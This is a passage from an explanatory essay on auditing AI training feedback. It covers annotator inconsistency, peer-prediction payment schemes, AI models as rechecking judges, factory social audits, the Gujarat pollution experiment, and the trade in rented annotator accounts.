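Each of these roles depends on annotators having a view that the label can record. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have one. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers with little connection to each other. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have given one because they were asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other research suggests that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording produces a different preference.

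Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two AI feedback datasets in which the same person had rated identical or similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The team used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistency in 20 percent of the PRISM pairs and 36 percent of the PluriHarms pairs.

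In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical each time. One annotator scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave nobody a plausible reason for a preference. It classed another 14 as preferences made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

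PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so the team tested whether rewording a request changed its score. Three of its seven pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. On these, 71 percent of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

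Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated requests as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average, than those who were less consistent. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as a shift in mean ratings caused by this filtering, but the detailed analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves of the annotators. If the halves contributed equally, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. The reversed verdicts would still matter a great deal to a developer training a model to refuse harmful requests.

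The best evidence that many answers aren't preferences is the repeated greeting, but the 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of cases the team had already selected for inconsistency. They are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also relies on the researchers' sense of what a person could plausibly care about. Someone might score the same greeting differently because of the other replies she had just seen, or because she used the scale carelessly. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but the gold-item arithmetic shows that people can pass such checks while being careless part of the time.

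Ratings from 0 to 100 are also an unusually hard test of consistency. A person can reliably prefer one café reply to the other while giving the better one 60 on Monday and 80 on Friday. The paper acknowledges that a choice between two concrete answers may be more direct, and that many judgments of clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Its evidence therefore applies most to ratings of contested questions, which are common in safety work.

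The link between consistency and severity calls for caution because an annotator who scores nearly every request at 100 has little room to contradict herself. Some of the "consistent" annotators may simply have been stern. Filtering by consistency, though meant to remove noise, could then change whose values the model learns. Vendors who knew that auditors rewarded consistency might also encourage annotators to give uniformly high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their filtering method produces a better reward model.

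Their case for measuring consistency still holds despite these objections. An auditor can't tell from a single label whether the annotator would give it again, but can tell from a small set of repeats. In the researchers' models, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor probably can't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person. However, annotators can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. To find that out, an auditor has to ask them how they understood the word.

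### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists and computer scientists have tried to make honest answers profitable even when nobody can check them. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Paying simply for agreement would be a mistake because it would reward annotators who make no effort. In the kappa example, an annotator who read everything would match her colleague 80 percent of the time, but one who always answered A would still match 70 percent of the time.

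A later version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removes the reward for this. The annotator earns a point if she matches a colleague on an item they both judged, and loses a point if her answer to a second item matches the colleague's answer to a third, unrelated one. With the same numbers, the careful annotator earns 0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22 points on average. An annotator who always answers A matches her colleague 70 percent of the time on both shared and unrelated items, so she earns nothing on average, and neither does one who clicks at random. The careful annotator's average payment is the numerator in the formula for kappa, so the scheme rewards agreement beyond chance.

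The method works only under four assumptions. The items must be similar enough that an annotator's answers to unrelated items provide a fair baseline. Most colleagues must answer honestly, because an annotator gains nothing by predicting honest answers that colleagues don't give. Annotators must judge the items separately. Finally, reading the item must be the best way to predict a colleague's answer.

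The last assumption is the weakest for chatbot replies. Suppose annotators tacitly settle on a rule to accept replies over 200 words and reject the rest, and half of the replies are that long. They agree every time on shared items and half the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 0.50 points, more than twice the reward for careful reading. They would earn the same by copying labels from one chatbot, if it accepted half of the replies and always gave everyone the same label for the same reply. On the candor questions that divide people 60 to 40, careful annotators would agree 52% of the time on both shared and unrelated items, so they would earn nothing.

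The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gives people who honestly hold minority opinions a better chance of earning a good score. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, on the theory that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. But annotators have to answer a second, rather odd question on every item, the theory requires large groups who reason alike about the evidence, and people who coordinate their answers can still defeat the scheme.

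None of these schemes can improve labels that have already been delivered, because they work by changing what annotators expect to earn. An auditor could still ask how a vendor's bonuses work. If the bonuses reward agreement with the majority, annotators have a reason to report what they expect others to say, so the vendor's agreement figures are weaker evidence of quality.

### Can an AI model do the rechecking?

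Expert relabeling is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to have a model do the rechecking for factual slips, ignored instructions and answers that plainly fail a rubric. A study of expert judgment suggests that this does not extend to the hard cases.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so there was no result to look up. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while the estimate for other experts was 77 percent. Most models scored near 50 percent, which is chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little, but those two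 models' skill at other tasks had not carried over to this one.

Two of the models' weaknesses would matter in an audit. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An auditor can correct for the first bias by presenting every pair in both orders, but has to discover biases like the second before correcting for them.

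Ten researchers in the study scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49 percent overall afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only among the judgments that researchers made after discussion and felt strongly confident about (65 of 353). The 77 percent figure comes from a benchmark that also required a clear gap between the two scores.

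So experts can supply fairly reliable answers for an auditor to use as gold items, but mostly where one option is clearly better. Such filtering removes close questions, where a shared bias does the most damage. The recorded discussions show what an auditor might learn by letting annotators and recheckers talk. About 37 percent of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, ambiguity about the prompt or ignorance of earlier research, all of which better procedures might fix. Another 44 percent don't look like errors, because they came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, or from different views of what makes research valuable.

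A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable, and Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned longer. But an annotator probably gets far less than ten minutes for an ordinary comparison.

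Another possibility is that the models were right and the experts wrong. Models can judge research very well when they have experimental results to learn from. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable scores, and the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the experts' compute to reach the same score. But if the feedback is meant to capture careful human judgment, a model that departs from that judgment is poorly suited to checking it, even where the model's own judgment is better. A model may also too readily approve labels that annotators got from a related chatbot, since it is likely to share the chatbot's preferences.

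## Why did factory auditors miss or hide violations?

Gold items, blind relabeling and comparison panels help only if someone carries them out properly and reports the results honestly. Clothing brands have relied on auditors to check their suppliers and report what they find since the 1990s, when reporters found sweatshop conditions at factories supplying Nike and other companies. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Partners for Dignity and Rights, recounts how companies lobbied against regulation by the US Congress and adopted codes of conduct instead. Private firms then began checking whether suppliers obeyed the codes.

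Missed or hidden violations have sometimes been deadly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a Pakistani factory that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of people, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited.

### How a social audit runs

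A brand picks a standard, which may be its own code or one that many companies share. It then hires an auditing firm or tells the factory to hire one. The factory may know the exact date of the visit (an announced audit), only the range of dates (semi-announced), or neither (unannounced). The auditors walk through the building, examine payroll and time records, and interview workers, nearly always on the premises. They then send a report with their findings and suggested corrections to whoever paid for the audit, but they have no power to make the factory change anything.

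Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current and former auditors, most with more than a decade of experience. Many complained about lack of time. A former employee of a European fashion brand said that auditors get one or two days to cover everything from wages to safety, and probably see only what the managers bring them. One investigation of an Asian manufacturer took 100 staff days, compared with four for two auditors on a two-day visit. It included dormitories and interviews away from work, and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

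Figures from ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, suggest how much these short visits miss. In Bangladesh, 30 percent of the workers who answered its phone surveys said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Over the same period, only 0.18 percent of its audits there recorded inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment. The figures for India were 28 percent and 0.8 percent. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of workers and the other a share of audits, and several workers may have witnessed the same incident. But an audit covers a whole factory, so a single credible account should be enough for a finding, and harassment reported by almost a third of surveyed workers is very unlikely to be confined to about one factory in 500.

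ELEVATE conceded in 2019 that social audits "are not designed to capture sensitive labor and human rights violations". It recommends adding surveys and other ways for workers to report problems. That is reasonable, but a brand can still publish a clean audit without mentioning which violations the auditors had little chance of finding.

### What factories do before the auditors arrive

Auditors' limited time matters more because they don't see factories on an ordinary day. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, interviewed workers from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, away from work and without their employers' knowledge. *Hidden Harm* (2021), its report, describes what they said about audit days.

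At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid young employees or sent them home when auditors came. Some waited in bathrooms, a cellar or a pump room. At one Indian mill, several workers said managers locked everyone under 18 in a room until the auditors left. A young worker in Myanmar said her manager put her on the night shift because auditors came during the day.

False papers helped factories deceive auditors. One Indian factory had more than 150 medical certificates of age on file. All but one of the workers Transparentem interviewed there were one to four years younger than their certificates stated. An auditor who compared the certificates with the factory's employee list would have found that they matched.

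Some checks led people to produce false evidence. The owner of two Malaysian factories asked for videotaped interviews to prove that migrant workers hadn't paid recruiters for their jobs. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers Transparentem interviewed there said recruiters had made them lie on camera. One had already paid about $1,650 when he said he had paid nothing. Workers who objected were told they would miss their flights. A labeling vendor's videos of annotators promising not to use chatbots would be similarly weak evidence.

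Managers also coach workers on what to say. Hla Tun, the pseudonym of a freelance auditor in Thailand and Myanmar, told Human Rights Watch that workers commonly deny doing any overtime, so the auditor has to ask indirectly, for example whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. Many workers have reason to cooperate, because they fear that after a bad audit the factory will lose its orders and they will lose their jobs. Some factories hire consultants to prepare false records and rehearse answers with workers. An industry expert told Human Rights Watch that this business was especially widespread in China but also common in Bangladesh, India and Malaysia.

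Three manufacturing groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia denied Transparentem's findings of deception. In one dispute, workers said their employer had given them keys to passport lockers so that auditors would think they had access, though they couldn't use them freely. The manufacturer denied it, and a local organization hired by one of its buyers found no evidence of deception. Transparentem didn't ask every worker about audits, and it investigated places where it had reason to expect abuse. Its interviews are good evidence of the methods factories use, but not of how common those methods are.

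### Findings that auditors leave out

Violations that auditors find can also be left out of the report. An auditor whom Human Rights Watch calls Than T. inspected a factory in Myanmar for a Japanese brand and submitted a report with more than 20 findings. Her supervisor sent it back with nine, explaining that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor, Hla Tun, discovered that a Thai factory was giving workers pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor asked for the finding to be sent by email instead of included in the report. Brands paid for both audits, so having the brand pay instead of the factory doesn't by itself remove the pressure to hide violations.

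Auditors described more pressure when factories hired them. The owner of an Asian auditing firm said that suppliers ask in advance whether an auditor is "strict or flexible" and hint that a flexible one could get 50 or 100 more audits. The auditor then knows what kind of report will bring in more work, even if the client never asks for a false one.

The best-documented case in Canning's report concerns V.K. Garment, a Thai factory that made clothes for the British supermarket chain Tesco. Intertek, a testing and inspection company, audited the factory every year from 2017 and found no major problems in the first three years. Workers later said that supervisors had rehearsed answers with them, warned them that a bad audit would close the factory, and shown the auditors false payroll records.

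In July 2020 a group of workers decided to show the auditors their real payslips. In two of three examples, their pay was 54 and 45 percent lower than the company's records stated. Intertek's auditors then wrote two reports on the same visit. One used SMETA, a common format that lets a factory share a single audit with many buyers. The other was a supplement for Tesco. Canning compares them:

| Subject | SMETA report | Report for Tesco |
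|---|---|---|
| Piecework | No pieceworkers, according to management | Nine of 25 workers interviewed said they did piecework |
| Minimum wage | Everyone earns at least the minimum | Pieceworkers have no guarantee of the minimum |
| Pay records | An "inconsistency" with other evidence; no mention of the workers' payslips | Detailed comparison of payslips with the signed payroll |
| Sunday work | One day off in seven, though missing records prevent confirmation | Half of the workers interviewed said they worked on Sundays |
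| Managers | Cooperative throughout | Little cooperation, suspected coaching, possibly false records |

So the auditors had noticed the evidence and given it to Tesco. But V.K. Garment owned the SMETA report and could decide which other companies saw it. Another buyer would have read in that report that the auditors couldn't fully verify wages and hours and that poor record-keeping was the likely cause, but nothing about the payslips.

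After the audit, managers demanded to know who had talked. In August the factory locked out 134 workers who had refused to sign new job applications. When workers complained to the Thai labor department, Intertek gave officials its reports, with short summaries in Thai. Despite the auditors' promise of confidentiality, the summaries named one of the complainants as someone who had raised no concerns about his pay. He later said he had been too frightened to tell the auditors the truth. The department and then a court cited his earlier answers when they rejected the workers' claims for unpaid wages.

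Canning obtained the documents that Intertek had supplied to the Thai authorities, so there is little doubt that the accounts differ, but Intertek's reasons are less certain. Former workers are suing Intertek and Tesco in Britain for negligence, and the case was still pending in June 2025. Intertek's Thai office didn't respond to Radio Free Asia's request for comment, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

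Intertek audited the premises of Brightway, a Malaysian glove maker, 19 months before inspectors found migrant workers living there in conditions that a government minister likened to modern slavery. When Reuters asked about the audits, Intertek wouldn't discuss them, but said that its work meets rigorous standards and undergoes regular independent audits, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It didn't say who conducts those independent audits. Canning adds that Intertek listed 50 violations of Malaysian labor law in its Brightway reports but declared in the executive summaries that there was no forced labor. Brightway's officials cited the summaries in their defense.

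### When a signature is the evidence

In two of Canning's cases, the dispute was mainly about what the workers' signatures meant. In 2020 the Hong Seng factory in Thailand, a Nike supplier, planned to close on certain days and asked workers to sign forms requesting unpaid leave. Thai law required the factory to pay at least 75 percent of wages during a suspension. Nike commissioned an investigation from ELEVATE and then announced that the leave had been "consensual and voluntary". The Worker Rights Consortium, an independent monitoring organization, had collected accounts of threats. Thai officials ruled in favor of the one worker who pursued his complaint to the end, finding that his signature showed only that he had received the information on the form.

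The Fair Labor Association, which Nike helped found, later hired a law professor to investigate. She interviewed 102 current workers, 100 of them at the factory, and found no "serious or systemic threat of coercion". Nine workers who had refused to sign described their meetings with managers, and eight of them said the managers hadn't intimidated them. This is only slight evidence against Canning's account of a climate of fear, because workers who refused to sign can say little about why others signed. Neither Nike nor ELEVATE's owner, LRQA, answered Radio Free Asia's questions about the case.

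At the Hulu factory in Cambodia, managers attached workers' payslips on top of resignation letters and asked for a thumbprint. Resigning would cost the workers their severance pay. Amazon, one of the factory's customers, hired the consultancy Impactt to investigate. Impactt acknowledged that the workers couldn't give informed consent, but it didn't treat the case as wrongful dismissal, and it calculated a lower severance payment than the Worker Rights Consortium had. Cambodia's Arbitration Council had already sided with the factory, though Canning and others consider the council corrupt.

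The thumbprints were real, so an auditor who checked only their authenticity would have found nothing wrong. Labeling vendors can produce similar records. If annotators must click "I have read the guidelines" before they can start earning, they will click it whether or not they have read them.

### How many audits are unreliable?

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong. The broadest evidence on how often audits go wrong comes from Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, who persuaded companies to share confidential data. In a summary for The Conversation, the Cornell team reported that about 45 percent of 40,458 audits relied on falsified or unreliable information.

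Overall, 45 percent of the audits were unreliable, but the rate was over 50 percent in China and India, which supplied 31,652 of the audits, or 78 percent. The rate among the remaining 8,806 audits can therefore have been at most about 27 percent, so the overall figure mostly reflects China and India. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of Kuruvilla's book, gives only the figure of over 50 percent for "certain countries". Sources disagree on the number of countries, though this doesn't affect the percentages. The Cornell summary mentions 11 besides China and India, which makes 13, whereas Transparentem and AsiaGlobal Online both give 12.

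An audit can be called unreliable without proof of fraud. Riles notes that the data came from a single trusted company, but neither the review nor the Cornell summary explains how anyone decided which audits to trust. Auditing firms grade their own evidence. ELEVATE, for example, says it marks information in its reports as transparent, inconclusive or inconsistent. If Kuruvilla's figure is based on grades like these, it measures how often auditors doubted the evidence. Lost time cards or muddled payroll records could cause such doubts even if nobody had lied.

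There is still good reason to suspect a lot of deliberate falsification. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did. Honest mistakes should make a factory look worse about as often as they make it look better, but these errors tended to make factories look better, much like the errors of annotators who always choose the flattering answer.

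The figure could also understate deception, because a factory that deceived its auditors completely would probably count as reliable. Two smaller sources that Transparentem cites also report evidence of deception. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40 percent said they had met workers who seemed coached. The Fair Labor Association reported that 40 percent of the suppliers it audited in 2010 had presented false wage records.

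Even without fraud, auditors can disagree. The Cornell team found a case in which one firm audited the same supplier more than once in the same period and reached very different conclusions. A buyer who saw only one of those reports could not have known that the firm had also reached a different conclusion.

### Who pays, and who does the looking

Short and colleagues studied what makes auditors more or less strict, using nearly 17,000 audits by one of the world's largest auditing firms at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team was all male, and when its members had less auditing experience or training.

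Conflicts of interest can explain the first result, but the researchers think auditors' habits and relationships also matter. A returning auditor may recheck the problems she noticed last time and overlook new ones, or may have become friendly with the managers. *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill's summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that auditors with more audit training found significantly more violations, but those with more formal education didn't. The researchers recommend rotating auditors and not letting factories pay for their own audits.

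The evidence for these recommendations is observational. Nobody assigned the auditors or the method of payment at random, so factories with different auditors or payment methods may also have differed in other ways. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might be better run, for instance, and a returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory had fixed the ones she found before. Statistical controls can adjust for such differences only if the firm recorded relevant data. The study also had no independent measurement of conditions in the factories, so a longer list of violations may come from a more careful auditor or from one who writes up every trivial fault.

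Other research supports the conclusion that an auditor's employer matters. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways of staffing audits at a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. This comparison, too, uses the number of recorded violations as a sign of quality. To test whether different incentives make auditors more truthful, researchers need to assign the incentives at random and check the auditors' reports against the facts.

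### The Gujarat experiment

Four economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, with pollution instead of working conditions. Gujarat had introduced environmental audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing to enforce its pollution standards. Each industrial plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than the required measurements cost, which suggests that many didn't take them.

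Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe how they worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample consisted of 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system during 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

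- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Technical staff from outside organizations back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits by taking the measurements again.
- In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accurate reporting.

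The researchers arranged back-checks at plants under the old system too, so they could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. About six months after the last audit, they ran an independent survey of pollution at all the plants.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, although actual pollution was usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the journal article on the experiment, reports that auditors under the old system found 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

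The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with how much readings vary from plant to plant. The reduction is still important because it shows that honest reports changed what the plants did as well as what the regulator knew.

A separate part of the experiment tested whether inspecting plants more often would help. The researchers randomly chose half of a larger group of plants for extra government inspections and hired recently retired regulator staff to carry them out. This roughly doubled inspections, from two a year per plant to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, especially of water standards, and threatened more of them with closure. But in the preliminary analysis, pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

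Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections had little effect because several steps separated an inspection from any penalty. The result shows that auditors can find more violations without much improvement in the conditions they inspect. So if a vendor's auditors start rejecting more of its feedback, a developer shouldn't assume that the feedback has improved. The result doesn't prove that more inspections are useless, or even that they work less well than better audits, since the two estimates aren't far apart.

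The experiment is unusually strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more honest. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because every plant under the new system got all three: random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks. The effect of the bonus is also hard to isolate, because it began in the second year, after auditors had already had their work rechecked for a year. An AI developer that paid for its vendors' audits but left out the back-checks would be relying on a system that the Gujarat experiment didn't test.

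Pollution is also easier to check than most training feedback. Two technicians who sample the same chimney a few days apart won't get identical readings, but they are measuring the same physical quantity against a fixed limit. Annotators have no comparable standard for close calls about candor, so a bonus for matching the back-checker would reward them for guessing the back-checker's preferences.

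The Gujarat auditors also reported to a state regulator that could punish the plants. That authority helped make it possible to assign auditors at random to plants that would probably have preferred to choose their own. A labeling vendor has to accept such terms only if its customers insist on them.

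## Can an audit establish who did the work?

The Gujarat auditors knew which chimney to measure, but clothing inspectors can't always be sure they are in the right building, because a supplier may pass an order to another factory without telling the buyer. An honest and thorough auditor would then report accurately on a factory that didn't make the clothes. Labeling vendors have a similar problem when the person who registered an account isn't the person using it.

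### Orders that moved without permission

Unauthorized subcontracting is hard to measure because suppliers have reasons to hide it. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) uses unusually good data from a middleman company in Asia that matches clothing brands with factories and supervises production. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,129 people, many of them garment workers, one division of the company began recording every order that a supplier sent to a factory outside the company's approved list without telling the buyer. Between October 2013 and May 2014, the division handled 32,477 orders from 226 factories, and suppliers subcontracted 36.4 percent of those orders without authorization.

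The middleman learned this from its quality checks. Building inspectors visited factories about once a year to decide which ones belonged on the approved list, while the middleman's own employees checked each order for defects during production. If a supplier had sent the order elsewhere, it told these employees where to go, because they had to see the clothes. They had visited unapproved factories before 2013 too, but the division hadn't kept a record. When it started keeping one, the division didn't tell suppliers or penalize anyone, which is probably why suppliers kept answering truthfully. An auditor of a labeling vendor might likewise learn more from the reviewers and project managers who deal with annotators every day than from identity documents.

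Of the 226 factories, 128 never moved an order without permission, 26 moved all of their orders, and 72 moved some. This last group handled 58 percent of the orders and moved about half of those, which was roughly four-fifths of all the unauthorized subcontracting. An auditor visiting one of these 72 factories could have watched people sewing the buyer's clothes and had no reason to suspect that other orders had been moved elsewhere.

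The strongest predictor of unauthorized subcontracting was whether the factory had done it with its previous order. If it had, it was 87 percent more likely to do it with the next one. Caro and colleagues suggest that an overloaded factory sends out its excess work, and that the next order usually arrives before the backlog clears. Some factories may also have made one decision for a whole batch of orders, such as the same shirt in several colors. Price had a smaller effect: when a buyer paid 25 percent less than the factory usually received for that type of garment, the likelihood of unauthorized subcontracting rose by 9 percent. Orders with longer deadlines were also more likely to be subcontracted without authorization, perhaps because brands order simple garments far ahead and small informal workshops can make them.

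The researchers then tested whether unauthorized subcontracting could be predicted. They fitted a simple statistical model to some of the orders, based on the factory's record and details such as price, then used it to predict which of the remaining orders would be subcontracted without permission. The model was right for more than 82 percent of them. Always guessing "no" would have been right for about 64 percent, so the model did better than guessing, but by less than the 82 percent figure alone suggests. For factories with no record, a second model predicted whether they would subcontract without permission at all. It was right for between 63 and 80 percent of the factories, compared with about 57 percent for always guessing "no".

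Caro and colleagues conclude that unauthorized subcontracting is largely predictable and that buyers can therefore manage it. But the better model depends on a record of past subcontracting, which the middleman had only just started to keep. In 2012 a brand could truthfully have said it didn't know where its shirts came from, even though it could have found out by asking the middleman, whose staff had been to see them.

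The 36 percent figure comes from one division of one company, which mostly supplied mass-market clothes to lesser-known North American brands, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for the whole industry. Brands with their own stores and website placed only 2 percent of the orders, and suppliers moved 6 percent of those, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Suppliers moved about half of the orders placed in China, Cambodia and Vietnam, but almost none of those placed in Bangladesh, which was under international scrutiny after Rana Plaza. Brands also tend to bypass middlemen for well-established products. The researchers decline to generalize and point out that an unapproved factory may treat its workers well.

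More auditing may not help if suppliers can hide what they do. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor in which a supplier responds to extra audits by putting more effort into hiding a practice than into stopping it. The middleman's records were informative partly because suppliers had nothing to lose by telling the truth. Annotators are unlikely to admit to sharing an account if the vendor bans everyone who admits it.

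### Suppliers that make nothing

In July 2025 a court in Milan placed Loro Piana, a cashmere label owned by the luxury group LVMH, under judicial administration for a year. The court found that workers had been exploited in Chinese-owned workshops in Italy that made the company's jackets, and it faulted the company's supervision of its suppliers. The work had reached the workshops through two intermediaries that had no manufacturing capacity. Loro Piana replied that its supplier had breached its obligations by concealing the subcontractors, and that the company had ended the relationship within 24 hours of finding out. Milan prosecutors have since pursued a similar case against the shoemaker Tod's.

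Audits that Loro Piana commissioned in 2022 and 2023 had not exposed the workshops. An auditor who visits an intermediary can confirm that the business is registered, pays its few employees and has a signed code of conduct, even if the sewing takes place in another town.

Comparing output with capacity would have been a better test. If a company delivers thousands of jackets and has no sewing machines, someone else is making them. In the data that Caro and colleagues studied, one factory delivered more than three times its monthly capacity in a single month. An auditor can apply the same test to annotators. An account that submits carefully written work for 20 hours a day, day after day, is probably used by more than one person. But the test only catches excess output, so it would miss one person who rents an account and works normal hours.

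### The trade in annotator accounts

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, a report by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers for AlgorithmWatch, describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups whose members buy, sell and rent annotators' accounts. The members most often mentioned Outlier, the Scale AI platform on which people write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Accounts at CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific were also for sale. Some customers buy an account outright. In other cases, the registered owner keeps the account and splits the pay with a "tasker" who does the work.

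The trade exists because vendors pay different rates in different countries. Suppose an American account earns $15 an hour and a Kenyan one earns $2, both within the range Privacy International reported. A tasker in Kenya who keeps 40 percent of the American rate makes $6 an hour, three times the local rate, and the account's owner makes $9 without doing any of the tasks.

One of the reporters went undercover twice, using the same alias. First, he posed as a resident of Spain and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The reporter broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo of his identity document, so nobody learned whether Outlier would have approved the account. He also paid another man $100 for a ready-made account, but the seller demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

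For the second test, the reporters advertised for taskers and offered them 40 percent of the earnings. They talked to seven people. One, in India, wanted to sell an Indian account for $25. The other six were in Kenya. One showed the reporters a Canadian account that he said he had worked on the week before for half the pay. Another provided images from an Italian account. A third said he managed a team of taskers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

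This is good evidence that people offer such accounts and that some taskers probably use them. It doesn't reliably show how common the practice is, because the people who answered were trying to impress a possible employer and at least one seller was a swindler. AlgorithmWatch also says criminal networks are taking over the management of accounts, which a handful of chats can't establish. Some sharing is fairly innocent, such as when family members take turns on one account.

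Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. If the man was telling the truth, the 40 blocked accounts suggest that these measures catch some people. But Outlier didn't directly answer the reporters' question about whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks.

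### What a rented account does to the feedback

Someone using a rented account may do excellent work. A Kenyan mathematician using an Italian account can check a proof as well as an Italian mathematician can, and perhaps better than the account's owner. But the developer can no longer rely on the owner's credentials, which matters most for medical or legal advice that the developer can't judge on its own.

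Claims about language skills can mislead in a similar way. An account's profile may list a native Italian speaker when the tasker has only good textbook Italian. The tasker may mark grammar correctly but miss that a reply sounds curt to someone from Naples. Because of the profile, a reviewer may defer to the tasker on the points where the tasker is least reliable.

When feedback is about values, account sharing most undermines claims about whose values the feedback represents. Suppose a developer asks people in Italy and Kenya whether a joke is offensive, and 70 percent of Italians but 40 percent of Kenyans would say yes. If Kenyan taskers are using 30 percent of the Italian accounts, the recorded Italian figure is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61 percent. The measured difference between the countries shrinks from 30 points to 21, and the developer might reasonably conclude that the same policy on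 jokes would suit both.

Statistical weighting can make this worse. Survey researchers often give extra weight to groups that are scarce in their sample. Suppose 50 of a project's 1,000 accounts belong to people over 60, and the developer wants that group to count for a quarter of the result. Each of the 50 accounts then gets five times the weight it would otherwise have. If taskers in their twenties are using ten of them, those ten make up 1 percent of all accounts but supply 5 percent of the weighted result. The demographic table in the vendor's report would still show the age balance the developer ordered.

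Another problem is that accounts run by one team don't give independent judgments. The man who complained about losing 40 accounts might have told all his taskers to favor the longer answer, or whatever else seemed to get work approved. On a question that divides careful people 60 to 40, just over a sixth of annotators can reverse the result by all choosing the less popular answer. His 40 accounts would be enough to do this in any project with fewer than 240 annotators, if each account did the same amount of work.

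### What each check proves

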